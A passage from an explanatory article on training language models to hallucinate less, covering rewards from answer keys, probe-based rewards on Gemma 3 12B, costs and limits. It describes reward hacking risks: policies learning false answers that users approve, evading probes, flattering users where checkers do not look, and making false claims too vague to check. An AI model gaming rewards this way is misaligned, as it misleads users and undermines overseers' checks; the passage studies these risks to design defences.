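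The method works against biased feedback only because c comes from an answer key. Leng and colleagues' remedies for overconfidence did not use one. Damani and colleagues' proof applies to any yes-or-no signal, including a user's thumbs-up. If users approve 70% of false answers and 60% of true ones, as in the earlier illustration, and a developer uses their approval as c, the false answer earns an average reward of 0.49 and the true one 0.36. The policy would learn to give the false answer and state 70% confidence, which would match the rate at which users approve it.

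### Reading signs of hallucination inside the model

A model's internal activations can contain information about a claim's truth that does not appear in its output. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this information to train Gemma 3 12B. The information was read with probes, which are small networks that predict one property of the text from a model's activations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training data for the probes by extracting the factual claims from Gemma's answers and checking them with web searches. One pair of probes learned to find claims and flag likely hallucinations. When these probes flagged a claim, the policy had to maintain, retract or correct it. A second pair of probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores became the reward for training the policy.

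To score a correction, the program always ran its text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the second pair of probes to that copy's activations. If the probes had used the activations of the policy being trained, training could have changed those activations to raise the score without improving the correction. With the frozen copy, the policy can raise its score only by changing the text.

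The text could still contain phrases that cause errors in the probes. Prasad and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by ratings of whether the correction was legible and on topic. Over 360 training steps, they found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but they acknowledge that longer training might change this.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure included choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, and it combines three effects:

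| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained policy made fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text made the rest of the answer more careful | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections resolved the flagged claims | 13% |

Only the first of these remains if an operator uses the trained policy without the probes. The original model, with the probes and corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on training the policy. The trained policy made about 63 claims per answer, the same as before, so the 10% reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

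Probes are also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing the rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Gemma's activations were also more informative than its own ratings. When the system chose among 256 attempted corrections, it succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often using the probes than using those ratings.

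The flags were correct about 85% of the time in use, but they caught only 56% of hallucinations, and the policy then mishandled 42% of the ones they caught. Repeated corrections occasionally made the rest of an answer deteriorate. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so an error in its judgement could appear as an improvement, although the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

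Probes would probably be weakest on facts that have changed, because the original model's activations may not indicate any uncertainty about an outdated answer. Freezing the model protects the reward from manipulation, but it limits the probes to what the model had learned by then.

### What the remedies need

All three remedies require the ability to train the policy. They differ in what else the developer must have.

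| Remedy | Labels | Reference sources | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Correct final answers for Li and Ng's method; none for Chen and colleagues' | Saved documents or live web search | Its text |
| Rewarding calibrated confidence | An answer key for every training question | None beyond the key | Its text, including a stated confidence |
| Probing activations | Claims that a stronger model has checked | Web search while preparing the labels | Its internal activations |

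A company that builds on someone else's model usually sees only the model's text output, so it can't use probes. It can still check claims before showing an answer to the user. For a narrow subject with good records, such as the company's own products, the most direct remedy is to check claims against current documents. Calibrated confidence suits subjects where past questions have known answers but new ones may not.

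Some answers cannot be checked by any of these methods. A forecast of India's population in 2050 cannot be verified until then. A question about a private conversation may have no written source, and whether a business plan is promising is partly a matter of judgement. An answer can also mislead by leaving out a warning, and a checker that examines only the claims in the text will not detect the omission.

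Most answers mix checkable claims with opinions, advice and emphasis. If a checker scores the claims and users' approval determines the rest of the reward, the policy can still earn more reward by flattering users in the parts that the checker ignores. It can also make a false claim too vague to check. A checker can easily refute "India passed China in 2015", but it might not treat "India's lead over China goes back further than people think" as a claim.
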